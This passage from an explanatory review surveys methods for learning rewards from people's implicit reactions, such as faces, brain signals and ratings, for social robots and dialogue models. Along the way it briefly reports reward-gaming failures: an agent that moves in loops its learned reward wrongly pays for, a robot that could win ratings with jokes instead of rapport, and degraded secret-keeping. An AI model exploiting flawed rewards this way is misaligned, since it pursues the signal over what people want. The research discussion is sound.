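Cui and colleagues obtained such examples by paying people according to an agent's score. Their framework, EMPATHIC, first trains a reaction mapping on a task with known rewards, then uses it on a task where the agent does not receive the rewards.

In the first stage, 17 participants each watched three episodes of Robotaxi, a game in which a yellow bus drives around an 8×8 grid. The bus scored +6 for picking up a passenger, −1 for hitting a roadblock and −5 for hitting a parked car. Participants started with $12 in poker chips, paid $4 to lease the bus for each episode, and gained or lost $1 for each point the bus gained or lost. The researchers intended these payments to make the participants' hidden reward function match the game's known one. They let participants choose a vehicle to increase their emotional investment, although the choice changed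 only the vehicle's appearance.

The bus did not learn during these sessions. It headed for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars at random and sometimes switched targets on the way, because the researchers expected surprises to provoke more reactions. They told participants only that they were recording reactions for research. This matters because the museum visitors in Li and colleagues' study moved their faces more when they knew their expressions would count as feedback.

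The six researchers then tested whether they could interpret the faces themselves. Each watched a shortened episode from every participant, with coloured squares hiding what the objects were, and ranked the three objects by reward. They scored the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of object pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It ranges from −1 to 1, and random guessing scores 0 on average.

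The mean was 0.209, or about 60% of pairs in the right order, which was not significantly better than guessing (p = 0.078). Individual averages ranged from −0.176 to 0.569. Only the best researcher clearly beat chance, and that result held after correcting for testing six people. This suggests that the faces contained usable information, though most of the researchers could not extract it.

### Matching reactions to events

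To match reactions to events, the software needs an estimate of the usual time between them. Two of the researchers marked seven gestures in the videos, such as nods, frowns and eye-rolls, without seeing the game. Smiles were common but did not correlate strongly with either good or bad events. Reactions tended to begin between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. Early reactions make sense in this game because an observer can see the bus heading for a parked car.

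A reaction could therefore belong to any event within a span of 6.4 seconds. In Knox and Stone's simulated car task, the agent spread each key press over only 0.4 seconds. If the bus picks up a passenger and hits a roadblock two seconds later, a frown one second after the crash falls within the usual range for both events.

The reaction mapping uses a fixed window of video around each event. It first combines consecutive frames into blocks by max pooling. The best window the researchers tried covered the block at the event and the 12 blocks after it. The mapping therefore largely ignores reactions that come before the event, and it can't produce an estimate until those 12 blocks have passed. When events happen in quick succession, their windows can overlap and include the same reaction.

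A person may also react to something other than the agent's behavior. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon describes a woman who looked confused and upset while playing Space Invaders with a computer-controlled partner. The woman had just lost her first life, but her face alone suggested that the partner had made a mistake. An observer who also sees the game can discount her reaction as feedback on the partner.

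EMPATHIC's mapping cannot do this, because its input includes neither the situation nor the agent's action. Cui and colleagues left them out so that the same mapping could work on other tasks. Leaving them out would be a serious weakness at Mara and Joel's table. If Joel answers the robot's question with a tactless joke and Mara frowns, the mapping could count the frown against the question.

### Training the mapping

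For each event, the network receives the action units and head movements in the window and outputs probabilities for the three rewards. Training reduces the loss

$$L = -\log p(r) - \lambda_1 \log p(\text{sign of } r) + \lambda_2 \lVert a - o \rVert$$

Here $p(r)$ is the probability the network gave the true reward, and $p(\text{sign of } r)$ is the probability it gave the correct sign. The last term trains the network to predict the gestures the researchers had marked, where $a$ is their annotation and $o$ is the network's prediction. The best settings were $\lambda_1 = 2$ and $\lambda_2 = 1$.

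The second term penalizes some mistakes more than others. Suppose the bus hits a parked car and the network gives −5 a probability of only 20%. If it gives 50% to +6 and 30% to −1, the first two terms add up to 3.0. If it gives 10% to +6 and 70% to −1, they add up to 1.8, because it gave a total probability of 90% to the event being bad.

Cui and colleagues also tried to train networks to predict longer-term quantities, such as how much an action improved the bus's prospects. These networks memorised the training data and did no better on new data than guessing the same value every time. One likely reason is that successive moments look almost the same on video but can have different labels. The problem is smaller for pick-ups and crashes, which usually have uneventful driving between them. Conversations rarely have such clear events or gaps.

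### Updating beliefs about the reward

In the second stage, the agent knows that the three objects are worth +6, −1 and −5 but not which is worth which. That leaves six possible rankings. After an event $q$ and a reaction $x$, the agent updates the probability of each ranking $m$:

$$P(m \mid q, x) \propto P(q \mid x, m)\,P(m)$$

To get $P(q \mid x, m)$, the agent looks up the reward that ranking $m$ gives to the object the bus just touched, then uses the probability the network assigned to that reward.

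For example, suppose all six rankings start equally likely. The bus picks up a passenger, and from the observer's face the network assigns a probability of 50% to +6, 30% to −1 and 20% to −5. Each ranking in which a passenger is worth +6 rises from 17% to 25%. The bus then hits a parked car, and this time the network assigns 20% to +6, 30% to −1 and 50% to −5.

| Passenger | Roadblock | Parked car | At the start | After the pick-up | After the crash |
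|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | −1 | −5 | 17% | 25% | 35% |
| +6 | −5 | −1 | 17% | 25% | 21% |
| −1 | +6 | −5 | 17% | 15% | 21% |
| −1 | −5 | +6 | 17% | 15% | 8% |
| −5 | +6 | −1 | 17% | 10% | 8% |
| −5 | −1 | +6 | 17% | 10% | 6% |

The correct ranking is now the most likely, although none of the network's predictions had a probability above 50%. The agent follows a policy that is approximately best for the most likely ranking and updates again after the next event.

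A strong initial belief can slow this down. In a test on recorded data, recovery was hardest when the initial belief gave 90% probability to the ranking that swaps roadblocks and parked cars. Observers' reactions to the two kinds of collision looked very similar, so evidence against this ranking accumulated slowly.

### How well EMPATHIC worked

The mapping ranked the three objects significantly better than chance on episodes held out from training. The observers in those episodes also appeared in the training data, so this did not test whether the mapping works on new people.

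In the live sessions, ten new people watched a bus that changed its behaviour in response to their faces. The bus scored higher than a random policy in nine sessions. In seven, the most likely rankings at the end were ones that lead to the best behaviour, but the agent had become confident in them in only three. The sessions took place early in the COVID-19 pandemic, so the researchers recruited friends and tested them at home. These observers were unpaid and had not practised the game, which probably made the test harder.

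The third test used a different task, in which a robot arm sorted cans into a recycling bin. Fourteen of the original participants watched, earning $2 for each can and losing $1 for each wrong item. The mapping estimated how positive their reactions were throughout each movement sequence. Averaging these scores over time and across people produced a ranking of eight sequences that had a $\tau$ of 0.70 with the true ranking (p = 0.034).

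This is good evidence that a mapping can transfer between tasks, but the result relied on pooling many people's faces, and Mara and Joel are only two people. The average scores also ranged only from 0.045 to 0.163, and the lowest was for a wrongly sorted box. The scores were useful for ranking the sequences, but an agent could not treat every positive score as a reward for good behavior, because even the mistake scored above zero.

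In all three tests, people sat and watched the agent. Cui and colleagues point out that people usually attend to their own tasks, so a robot would also have to infer whether a person is reacting to it. The original participants were mostly computer science students who sat alone in a room.

Using money is a bigger obstacle for social goals. Payment worked because the researchers could compute the bus's score, and nobody can compute rapport in the same way. The researchers could pay Mara and Joel according to the rapport they reported, but the pair might then exaggerate their ratings or act friendlier than they felt.

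Ratings could replace money in the first stage. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (2026) uses data from people who followed a robot through a virtual warehouse. The software paused at random intervals to collect their ratings of the robot's competence and clarity. The model learns to predict a high or low rating from the preceding eight seconds of movement, so that the robot can change its behaviour when the predicted rating is low. Designers of a social robot could similarly interrupt volunteers during training so that the robot would not have to interrupt Mara and Joel later.

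### Brain signals and pizza toppings

Other researchers have looked for implicit feedback that is easier to interpret than a face. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) uses error-related potentials, electrical responses in the brain that occur when a person notices a mistake. A network estimates the probability $p$ that a brain recording contains such a response, and the reward is $1 - p$. The agent also receives rewards for completing the task and penalties for collisions.

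A simulated robot arm learned to move an object past obstacles using error signals recorded from 12 people who had worn electrodes while watching another robot make mistakes. Late in training it succeeded in 39% of attempts, compared with 54% for an agent with a detailed hand-written reward and none for an agent that received only the task rewards and collision penalties. Because the software replayed these recordings and nobody reacted to the arm itself, the experiment shows that an agent can learn from noisy error signals if people produce them at the right moments. The method also requires an electrode cap, which most office workers would object to wearing at lunch.

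Candon, whose early work drew on EMPATHIC, told AIhub that learning from implicit feedback alone was "just so hard". Candon now combines it with explicit feedback, and argues in *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users* (2026) that combining the two gives robots more information without increasing the burden on people.

One version uses what people do instead of how they look. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a robot passes ingredients to a person who assembles a pizza. If the person adds cheese before sauce, the robot infers that it should also pass the cheese first. It assumes that people choose an action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability

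$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta R_H(s,a)}$$

where $R_H$ is the person's reward and a larger $\beta$ means more consistent choices. Button presses provide evidence about the same preferences.

In simulations, combining actions and button presses clearly reduced the error in the estimated preferences, but the simulated person pressed a button at every step. With 21 real participants, the error was 0.849 for the combination, 0.911 for actions alone and 1.005 for buttons alone, and the overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Actions alone did slightly better than the combination on a second measure, the share of the robot's choices that conflicted with the person's preferences (33% against 36%).

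Mara's actions could be useful at the table too. If she changes the subject whenever the robot asks about family, that is evidence of her preferences even if her face shows nothing. However, the pizza method assumes the person and the robot should follow the same preferences. Mara may enjoy talking about her family and still not want a robot to ask about it.

### Potential-based shaping

Once the robot has an estimate of how people feel, it can treat that estimate as part of the goal, or only as a hint about how to reach a goal that somebody has already defined.

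Ferreira and Lefèvre, in *On the use of social signal for reward shaping in reinforcement learning*, took the second approach with a spoken dialogue system for tourist information. The system lost 1 point per turn and gained 20 if it met the user's request. Since most of the reward came at the end, the system had little information about which turns had helped. Ferreira and Lefèvre added a social reward after every turn:

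$$R_{\text{social}} = \gamma\,\psi(s_{t+1}) - \psi(s_t)$$

Here $\psi$ is the potential, a score from −1 to 1 for how positive the user's signals are in a given situation. If the potential rises from 0.5 to 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.95, the social reward is $0.95 \times 1 - 0.5 = 0.45$. If the potential then stays at 1, the next social reward is −0.05, so the system is rewarded for improving the user's mood but not for keeping it high.

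This form has a useful property, which Ng and colleagues proved in 1999. When the agent adds up the discounted social rewards over $T$ turns, all the intermediate potentials cancel out:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\psi(s_{t+1}) - \psi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T \psi(s_T) - \psi(s_0)$$

The starting potential $\psi(s_0)$ does not depend on what the agent does. If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of the conversation, every policy gets the same total social reward from a given starting point. Adding the social reward therefore does not change which policy is best.

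For instance, suppose the potential goes from 0 to 1 when Joel smiles and back to 0 when the smile fades. The first change gives a reward of 0.95. The second gives a reward of −1, which is −0.95 after discounting, so the smile adds nothing to the total reward. The smile can still speed up learning, because the agent gets a hint immediately instead of waiting for the end.

Shaping is therefore fairly safe. If the robot misinterprets a smile, it may learn more slowly, but its goal does not change. For the same reason, shaping cannot add a social goal to a task reward. Ignoring discounting, a successful five-turn conversation with the tourist system earns 15 points, and a friendlier seven-turn one earns 13. With shaping, the shorter conversation still scores two points more, however much the user enjoyed the longer one. A direct reward of 3 points for enjoyment would make the friendlier conversation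 score higher, but then a misread smile could change which behaviour earns the most reward.

The goal of Mara and Joel's robot is rapport, so its designers need to reward rapport directly. They could also use shaping, for example to give the robot early hints about a rating that arrives only at the end of the conversation.

Ferreira and Lefèvre reported that their simulated experiments supported the approach, but they simulated the social signals as well as the users. They computed the signals from task progress. For example, if a simulated user asked for a bar that serves beer and the system suggested a wine bar, the user's correction counted as a negative signal. Signals computed this way are bound to be informative about the task, so real smiles would probably help less.

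### Rewards after people leave

Reactions stop when people leave the room, and a robot that keeps learning may then lose what they taught it. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) simulated this with an agent on a 5×5 grid. A simulated caregiver gave the agent 0.4 points each time it reached a green square, and each step forward deducted 0.045 points. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver disappeared, and the agent's performance soon fell to zero because it still lost points by moving and no longer earned any.

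TAMER avoids this problem by not updating when the trainer presses no button. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner instead had the agent train a second network, while the caregiver was present, to predict the caregiver's reward for each action. Its total reward became

$$U = R_e + P\,R_s + (1 - P)\,R_i$$

where $R_e$ is the reward from the environment, $R_s$ is the caregiver's reward and $R_i$ is the network's prediction. $P$ is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. With this internal reward, the agent kept reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

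Learning from the internal reward after the caregiver leaves helps when the situation changes, although stopping all learning would be simpler. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents on grids with one obstacle and then moved them to grids with five. Agents that kept learning from the internal reward did significantly better than agents whose policy was fixed. Recognising that an action deserves a reward can be easier than planning the whole route to it, so the reward network may work on a new grid before the policy does.

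The internal reward can also be wrong. When the researchers trained the network on a twelfth of the data, the agent received more internal reward after the caregiver left but reached fewer green squares, because it had learned to move in loops that the network mistakenly rewarded.

A further experiment comes closer to a social goal. The caregiver rewarded the agent when another player reached a goal, which required the agent to move a boulder out of that player's way. The agent kept helping after the caregiver left. The caregiver rewarded the outcome itself, but Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that a person might more naturally praise the agent for moving the boulder. The agent could then learn that moving boulders is the goal. Similarly, if Mara and Joel smile whenever the robot gets them talking about food, it could learn to value talk about food instead of rapport.

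The simulated caregiver also gave the right reward every time and never changed its standards. Mara and Joel's robot would have to build its internal reward from noisy estimates of what their facial expressions mean. If their preferences later changed, the robot could not detect the change while nobody was there to react.

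## Dividing one conversation's rating among its turns

A session rating from Mara and Joel doesn't require guessing what a smile means, but it covers everything the robot did. That makes credit assignment much harder than in Tetris, where each button press followed one move.

### Four questions and one rating

Suppose the robot asked four questions, and Joel rated the conversation 3 out of 4 at the end. He had laughed after the first question, shown no reaction after the second and third, and smiled after the fourth. Infinitely many sets of four rewards add up to 3, so his rating alone can't determine the reward for each question. The table shows three of these sets. The last column gives the average squared difference between the rewards and Joel's reactions, with a laugh or smile counted as 1 and a blank face as 0.

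| Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Sum | Mismatch with reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 3 | 0.31 |
| 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 3 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 3 | 1.06 |

The rating fits all three rows equally well. Joel's reactions favour the second.

More ratings would also help. If conversations that included a question about food regularly got higher ratings than similar ones without it, software could infer that the question was worth asking. But real conversations rarely differ in only one turn, and they have many. Those in CANDOR, the collection of recorded video conversations, average 159 turns.

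### GELI

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, combine the rating with the listener's face. Their method is called GELI, short for "global explicit" and "local implicit" feedback. Its reward model reads the conversation so far and the next utterance, and outputs a reward $r_t$ for that utterance. For a conversation with $T$ turns and a rating $R$, the rating loss is

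$$L_{\text{rating}} = \Big(R - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big)^2$$

The face loss is the average over turns of

$$(f_t - r_t)^2$$

where $f_t$ is 1 if a classifier labels the listener's expression as happy and 0 otherwise. Training reduces a weighted combination:

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{rating}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{face}}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, if each reward could be chosen freely, the best rewards for Joel's conversation would be about 1.24, 0.24, 0.24 and 1.24. If he had reacted in the same way but rated the conversation 1, they would be 0.76, −0.24, −0.24 and 0.76. His reactions determine the differences between turns, and his rating determines the overall level. The real reward model is more constrained because it must predict rewards from words alone. If similar questions get laughs in one conversation and blank faces in another, its predicted rewards for them will fall somewhere in between.

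The face loss relies on a fixed rule about smiles, which is a problem because people also smile at mistakes. Lee and colleagues describe the loss as reward shaping, but it lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping, so a misread smile can change which replies get the most reward.

Adding up every turn's reward at each training step would be slow, so GELI samples some of the turns, adds up their rewards and scales up the result. This sampling favours nearly equal rewards. Suppose the software samples two of Joel's four turns and doubles their sum. Equal rewards of 0.75 always give the correct total of 3, but rewards of 1.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 1.25 give 1, 3 or 5, depending on which two turns the software draws. A third of the possible samples therefore give the wrong total even if the division is correct. This probably helps explain why Lee and colleagues found that the rewards learned from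 ratings alone varied little and often converged to the mean.

CANDOR contains 1,656 conversations between people, averaging 31 minutes. Afterwards, participants rated how positive or negative they had felt. Lee and colleagues trained the reward model on 500 of these conversations and the language model on another 600. Only about 2% of the ratings were below 50 out of 100, so the reward model had few examples of conversations that had clearly gone badly.

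Always predicting the average rating would have given a typical error of about 16 points. GELI's typical error was about 13, so its rewards accounted for only about 28% of the variation in ratings. However, the rewards did reflect the listener's facial expressions. Utterances that came with a happy expression received 0.063 more reward than others, compared with 0.007 more from a reward model trained on ratings alone.

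Finally, Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning to adjust Llama 2, an open language model, so that its replies would receive more of this reward. A penalty kept it from differing too much from the original model. The reward model needs no camera at this stage because it was already trained on the faces in the recordings. But this means it can only reward questions that people like Joel tended to enjoy, and cannot detect that Joel himself disliked one.

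### A language model divides the rating

*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback*, the 2025 successor to GELI, replaces the fixed rule about smiles with a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini. The model receives the transcript, the final rating and descriptions of the listener's behaviour during each utterance, such as pitch, gaze, nods and facial expression. The descriptions cover only the listener because the listener gave the rating. The prompt instructs o3-mini to give each of the other speaker's utterances a positive, negative or zero score, with all the scores adding up to the rating. A smaller model then learns to predict these scores from text.

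In principle, o3-mini can interpret a smile after a joke differently from a smile after an awkward question. In one conversation, a speaker asked whether the listener had finished college. When o3-mini had only the transcript, it gave the question a neutral or slightly positive score, as GELI's reward model did. When it also had the listener's reactions, it gave a clearly negative score. The negative score is plausible because the question could embarrass someone who had dropped out, but nobody asked the listener how the question felt. The researchers also warn that small changes to the prompt can change the scores considerably.

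It is unclear how much the reactions influenced the final reward model. Utterances that came with a happy expression received only 0.012 more reward than others, compared with 0.063 more under GELI. Perhaps o3-mini relied mainly on the words, or perhaps the smaller model could not use text to predict scores that depended on facial expressions.

### What readers preferred

*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* compared the methods using 300 crowd workers, who read part of a conversation followed by replies from several models. The workers could select every reply that fitted a description, such as connecting emotionally with the user or failing to make sense. The table shows the percentage of replies that fitted each description. The emotional-support conversations come from a separate collection, ESConv.

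| Training of Llama 2 | Connection, CANDOR | Made sense, CANDOR | Connection, emotional support | Made sense, emotional support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 20.67 | 94.33 | 16.99 | 92.04 |
| Rating alone | 2.67 | 69.00 | 19.93 | 61.95 |
| Facial expression alone | 12.67 | 90.00 | 29.02 | 96.97 |
| GELI | 27.00 | 87.00 | 35.08 | 91.95 |
| o3-mini, transcript only | 23.67 | 93.67 | 28.07 | 83.01 |
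| o3-mini, transcript and reactions | 25.00 | 94.67 | 31.94 | 77.04 |

On CANDOR, training on the rating alone or on facial expressions alone made the model worse at connecting with people, while training on both made it better. The model trained on ratings alone did especially badly, and one of its replies opened with a stage direction about blinking nervously.

The emotional-support results do not fit this pattern. Facial expressions alone improved connection considerably, and ratings alone scored slightly higher than the original model, although that gain was small compared with the variation between test samples. Using both signals still improved connection the most, but the claim that either signal alone is harmful holds only for CANDOR.

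o3-mini also did not improve on GELI for connection in either set. On CANDOR, its advantage was that its replies still made sense, whereas GELI's made sense less often than the original model's. This advantage disappeared on the emotional-support conversations. Readers thought the replies trained with o3-mini and reactions were the most likely to make the user feel positive (36.03%, compared with 29.08% for GELI), but found them less sensible, and people looking for emotional support may not want a cheerful reply that doesn't address what they said.

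The results on SODA, a set of conversations written by GPT-3.5, are weak evidence that the reactions helped, because the difference was about three replies in a hundred. Connection was 4.67% with the transcript alone and 7.67% with the reactions included, compared with 6% for the original model.

In the original GELI study, the connection scores on CANDOR were 21.33% for ratings alone, 22.67% for facial expressions alone, 30.67% for the original model and 39.67% for the combination. The later study found the same order, which is encouraging, but its percentages are very different. Readers in the two studies chose among different sets of replies, so the percentages are only comparable within a study.

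Both studies trained each model only once. Their reported margins of error reflect variation between test samples, so they don't show whether retraining would produce the same order. The researchers chose Llama 2, which dates from 2023, partly because the training data of newer versions might include CANDOR. A current model might gain less from this training, or gain in different ways.

A bigger problem is that the judges read replies without taking part in a conversation. The replies people actually gave in CANDOR scored only 6.33% for connection, far below those of the original Llama 2. One of these human replies was "All right," which can be a good way to let someone continue talking but looks dull on a page beside several warm sentences.

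### Scoring the goal and the relationship

A rating of how pleasant a conversation felt may also not measure whether the conversation served its purpose. The robot could get good ratings by telling jokes for twenty minutes while Mara and Joel hardly spoke to each other. *SOTOPIA-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) scores each utterance on several dimensions to try to avoid this kind of problem.

They train a language model in Sotopia, a simulated environment in which two models play characters with private goals. In one scenario, Naomi tries to persuade Sophia to share the only blanket on a cold camping trip. After the conversation, a judge based on GPT-4o scores how it turned out. GPT-4o then rereads the whole conversation and estimates how much each utterance contributed. For utterance $t$ and dimension $d$, the reward is

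$$r_{t,d} = S_d\,A_{t,d}$$

where $S_d$ is the score for the whole conversation and $A_{t,d}$ is the utterance's contribution, between 0 and 1. If Naomi's offer to sit nearer the fire has a contribution of 0.8, it earns 7.2 in a conversation with a goal score of 9, but only 2.4 in one with a score of 3. These rewards do not have to add up to the conversation's score.

The software rescales each dimension's rewards to a 0-to-1 range, then averages the rewards for three dimensions: progress towards the goal, the relationship, and useful knowledge gained. A reward model learns to predict this average from the conversation up to the turn being scored. The language model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, first learns to imitate conversations by GPT-4o and then trains on the predicted reward.

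Yu and colleagues compared several ways of rewarding utterances on 14 difficult scenarios. GPT-4o rated goals from 0 to 10 and relationships from −5 to 5.

| Reward | Goal | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| None, imitation only | 6.76 | 2.49 |
| Goal, same reward for every utterance | 5.61 | 1.84 |
| Goal, all credit to one utterance | 6.64 | 2.74 |
| Goal, shares that add up to the score | 6.74 | 1.82 |
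| Goal, free scores | 7.21 | 2.49 |
| Relationship, free scores | 7.24 | 3.61 |
| Goal, relationship and knowledge, free scores | 7.81 | 3.41 |

Dividing the goal score into shares that add up to it did no better than imitation, which casts some doubt on GELI's assumption that a conversation's rating is the sum of its turns' scores. One possible reason is that a good remark gets a smaller share in a conversation with many other good remarks. But the evidence is mixed, because when Yu and colleagues used the reward models only to pick the best of several candidate replies, the version with shares that add up scored 7.20, compared with 6.85 for the three-dimensional version.

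Training on the relationship alone improved goal scores as much as training on the goal alone. In these scenarios, getting on with someone seems to help you get what you want from them. Training on all three dimensions together improved goal scores further, and relationship scores were only slightly lower than when training on the relationship alone.

The goal score was sensitive to the choice and weighting of dimensions, though. Doubling the weight of any one of the three lowered it to between 7.05 and 7.41, and adding a fourth dimension for believable behaviour lowered it to 6.30, below the score for imitation. Qualities outside the reward can also get worse. Across all 90 scenarios, the score for keeping secrets, which runs from −10 to 0, was −0.06 for the model trained on goals and −0.61 for the model trained on all three dimensions.

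When GPT-4o had to score each utterance without seeing what came next, the final goal score dropped from 7.81 to 6.69. This makes sense, since a question that embarrasses Joel may look harmless until he answers it. GPT-4o's scores for individual utterances matched those of four human annotators fairly well, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.77.

The improvement from adding dimensions is much less certain. Trained annotators read 28 conversations for each method and gave average goal scores of 5.80 for the model trained on goals alone and 5.89 for the three-dimensional version. This difference of 0.09 is much smaller than the 0.60 difference in GPT-4o's ratings. The three-dimensional model used about 77 words per utterance, compared with 52 for the goal-only model and 37 for imitation, and the extra length may have raised GPT-4o's ratings more than the annotators'.

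### Credit across a whole conversation

Sotopia-RL trains on one utterance at a time, so the model is not trained to make remarks that help several turns later. *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains on complete conversations, typically of 10 to 20 turns.

After each turn, a language model scores the agent's utterance on six dimensions: progress towards the goal, strategy, sensitivity to the other person, consistency with the character, coherence, and the quality of the turn. For each dimension, it writes two to four pass-or-fail criteria that fit the situation, such as whether the agent proposed a specific time limit. The score is the share of criteria the utterance meets.

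The weights change as the conversation develops. In a simplified example with two dimensions, suppose a pushy remark scores 0.9 for the goal and 0.2 for sensitivity, while a warm remark scores 0.4 and 0.9. If sensitivity has 70% of the weight early on, the warm remark scores higher overall, 0.75 to 0.41. If the goal has 70% of the weight in the middle, the pushy remark scores higher, 0.69 to 0.55. Fixed weights would favor the same kind of remark throughout the conversation.

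The reward for each turn is 0.3 times the weighted score $p_t$. The last turn also earns a reward for the outcome $O$:

$$r_t = 0.3\,p_t \quad (t < T), \qquad r_T = 0.3\,p_T + O$$

Suppose four turns score 0.6, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, and the outcome counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. With a discount factor of 0.95, the total reward from the first turn onwards is 1.63 if the conversation succeeds and 0.77 if it fails. The opening remark therefore gets some credit for the success, even though it came three turns earlier.

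But a conversation may succeed in spite of a bad remark. To allow for this, SocialRL trains a value network, which predicts the total reward $V(s_t)$ that the agent can expect from the current situation. In its simplest form, the credit for a turn is

$$A_t = G_t - V(s_t)$$

where $G_t$ is the total discounted reward from that turn onwards. Suppose the two characters are close to agreement and the network expects 1.5. If the agent says something clumsy and ends up with 1.4, the credit is −0.1, so training makes the remark less likely. GRPO, the algorithm Sotopia-RL uses, compares rewards with the average of a group of samples instead. If SocialRL applied GRPO to whole conversations and the group average were 0.9, the clumsy remark would get credit of +0.5 because the conversation had already been going well.

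### Results from simulated conversations

Wang and colleagues trained four small language models and tested them on four sets of social scenarios. On average, the models achieved their goals 9.2 percentage points more often than before training, after the researchers converted goal scores to a common scale. On one benchmark, training Qwen2.5-7B raised its success rate from 42.3% to 52.3%. Its relationship score, which measures its effect on the other character's attitude on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.311 to 0.358. When the researchers trained the same model with their own implementation of Sotopia-RL, its success rate rose to 48.6%, but its relationship score fell to 0.260. GPT-5.5, without any of this training, scored higher on both measures, at 69.0% and 0.388.

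Combining goal and relationship did not always improve both scores. On the 14 difficult Sotopia scenarios, Qwen2.5-7B's goal score rose from 4.55 to 5.99 out of 10 after training, while its relationship score barely changed, from 1.83 to 1.81.

The researchers also removed parts of the method and tested Qwen2.5-7B in conversations with GPT-5.5.

| Version | Goals achieved | Relationship change |
|---|---|---|
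| Before training | 52.5% | 0.458 |
| Full SocialRL | 63.3% | 0.516 |
| Final outcome only | 53.2% | 0.460 |
| Without progress towards the goal | 55.3% | 0.486 |
| Without sensitivity to the other person | 61.8% | 0.401 |
| Equal weights throughout | 58.7% | 0.472 |
| GRPO instead of a value network | 53.4% | 0.436 |

Training on the final outcome alone achieved almost nothing, which agrees with the CANDOR results for ratings alone. A value network can in principle trace an outcome back to earlier turns, but one result per conversation seems too little for it to learn from.

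With sensitivity removed, training still improved the model's ability to achieve its goals by about as much, but it pushed the relationship score below its level before training. This is the study's best evidence that designers should reward the relationship separately instead of hoping it will improve along with the goal, as it did in Sotopia-RL's simulations.

The comparison with equal weights overstates how much the changing weights helped. A hand-written schedule that also shifted weight from the relationship to the goal reached 60.4% and 0.487. Letting the language model choose the weights added another 2.9 percentage points.

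All these rewards and scores come from language models that judge simulated conversations. To check them, Wang and colleagues had three people rate 100 of the conversations. The human ratings correlated with the automatic scores at 0.82 for individual turns, 0.93 for goals and 0.95 for relationships, so the models predicted human readers' judgments well. But Sotopia-RL and SocialRL were tested only in conversation with other language models. People might be less persuaded than GPT-5.5 by a well-placed compliment from a machine.

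The goals also differ from those of a robot mediating between two people. In one SocialRL scenario, Ethan has to get Benjamin to take faster turns in a board game without offending him. Before training, the model playing Ethan is supportive, and Benjamin decides on a one-minute limit himself. After training, Ethan proposes a timer and Benjamin agrees to ninety seconds. The relationship improves equally in both versions, but the judge gives Ethan a goal score of 0 in the first, because he did not come up with the one-minute limit, and 1 in the second. At Mara and Joel's table, the first version might be better. A robot rewarded for coming up with solutions itself could learn to interrupt just as the two of them are starting to work things out.

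## Robots that adapt to people's reactions during an interaction

Language models trained with SocialRL finish learning before they meet a new partner, but a robot can keep learning while it talks to Mara and Joel. After each question, it measures their reactions and converts them into a reward. It uses the reward to update its estimate of how well that kind of question works, then uses the estimate to choose the next question.

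The main constraint on this loop is how little data the robot gets. A robot that asks one question a minute gets at most twenty reactions in a twenty-minute conversation. The Tetris algorithms that learned without a trainer made no progress in their first 500 games, and few people would sit through 500 conversations with a robot that wasn't improving. Akalin and Loutfi note that long training sessions also tire people and wear out the robot's hardware. Developers can train the robot in simulation first, but then they have to simulate how people react, which is what the robot is supposed to learn.

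### What a robot can learn from twenty reactions

The simplest version of the problem is a multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among a few actions and sees a reward after each one. Suppose questions about food make Joel laugh 50% of the time and questions about work 30% of the time. The robot asks ten of each, then sticks with the kind that got more laughs, choosing at random if they tie. It will pick food about 82% of the time.

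If there are six kinds of question, with food at 50% and the other five at 30%, the robot can ask only three questions of each kind in the same conversation. Its chance of picking food falls to 35%, about twice what it would be by guessing.

| Kinds of question | Times it asks each | Total questions | Chance of picking the best kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 82% |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 35% |
| 6 | 80 | 480 | 98% |

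These figures assume that the robot detects laughs perfectly. If it is right only 66% of the time, which was the accuracy of the network trained on museum visitors' faces in the least expressive group, it will record laughs after 50% of food questions and 44% of work questions. It then needs about ten times as many questions to tell the two topics apart equally well.

A robot can do somewhat better by asking more of the questions that seem to work. One method, Thompson sampling, keeps two numbers for each kind of question, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which usually start at 1. With a reward $r$ of 1 for a laugh and 0 otherwise, the update is

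$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha + r, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta + (1 - r)$$

The robot estimates the chance of a laugh as $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. For each kind of question, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ also define a probability distribution, which is wide when the robot has little evidence. Before each question, the robot draws a random value from each kind's distribution and asks a question of the kind with the highest value. A kind it has rarely tried sometimes gets the highest value because its distribution is wide, so the robot tries it again.

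The starting values can reflect what the robot has learned from other people. If food questions made about half of its previous acquaintances laugh, it could start at $\alpha = \beta = 10$. Two blank faces from Joel would then lower the estimate from 50% to 45%, whereas with starting values of 1 they would lower it to 25%. But if Joel dislikes talking about food, it would take twenty blank faces in a row to lower the estimate to 25%.

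### Pooling reactions from shoppers

Another way to get more data is to learn one policy for everybody. In *What you reward is what you learn*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) put a Sota robot next to the floor map in a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days. Before each of more than 1,400 encounters, they used Thompson sampling to choose one of six speaking styles, each combining slow, normal or fast speech with concise or detailed answers.

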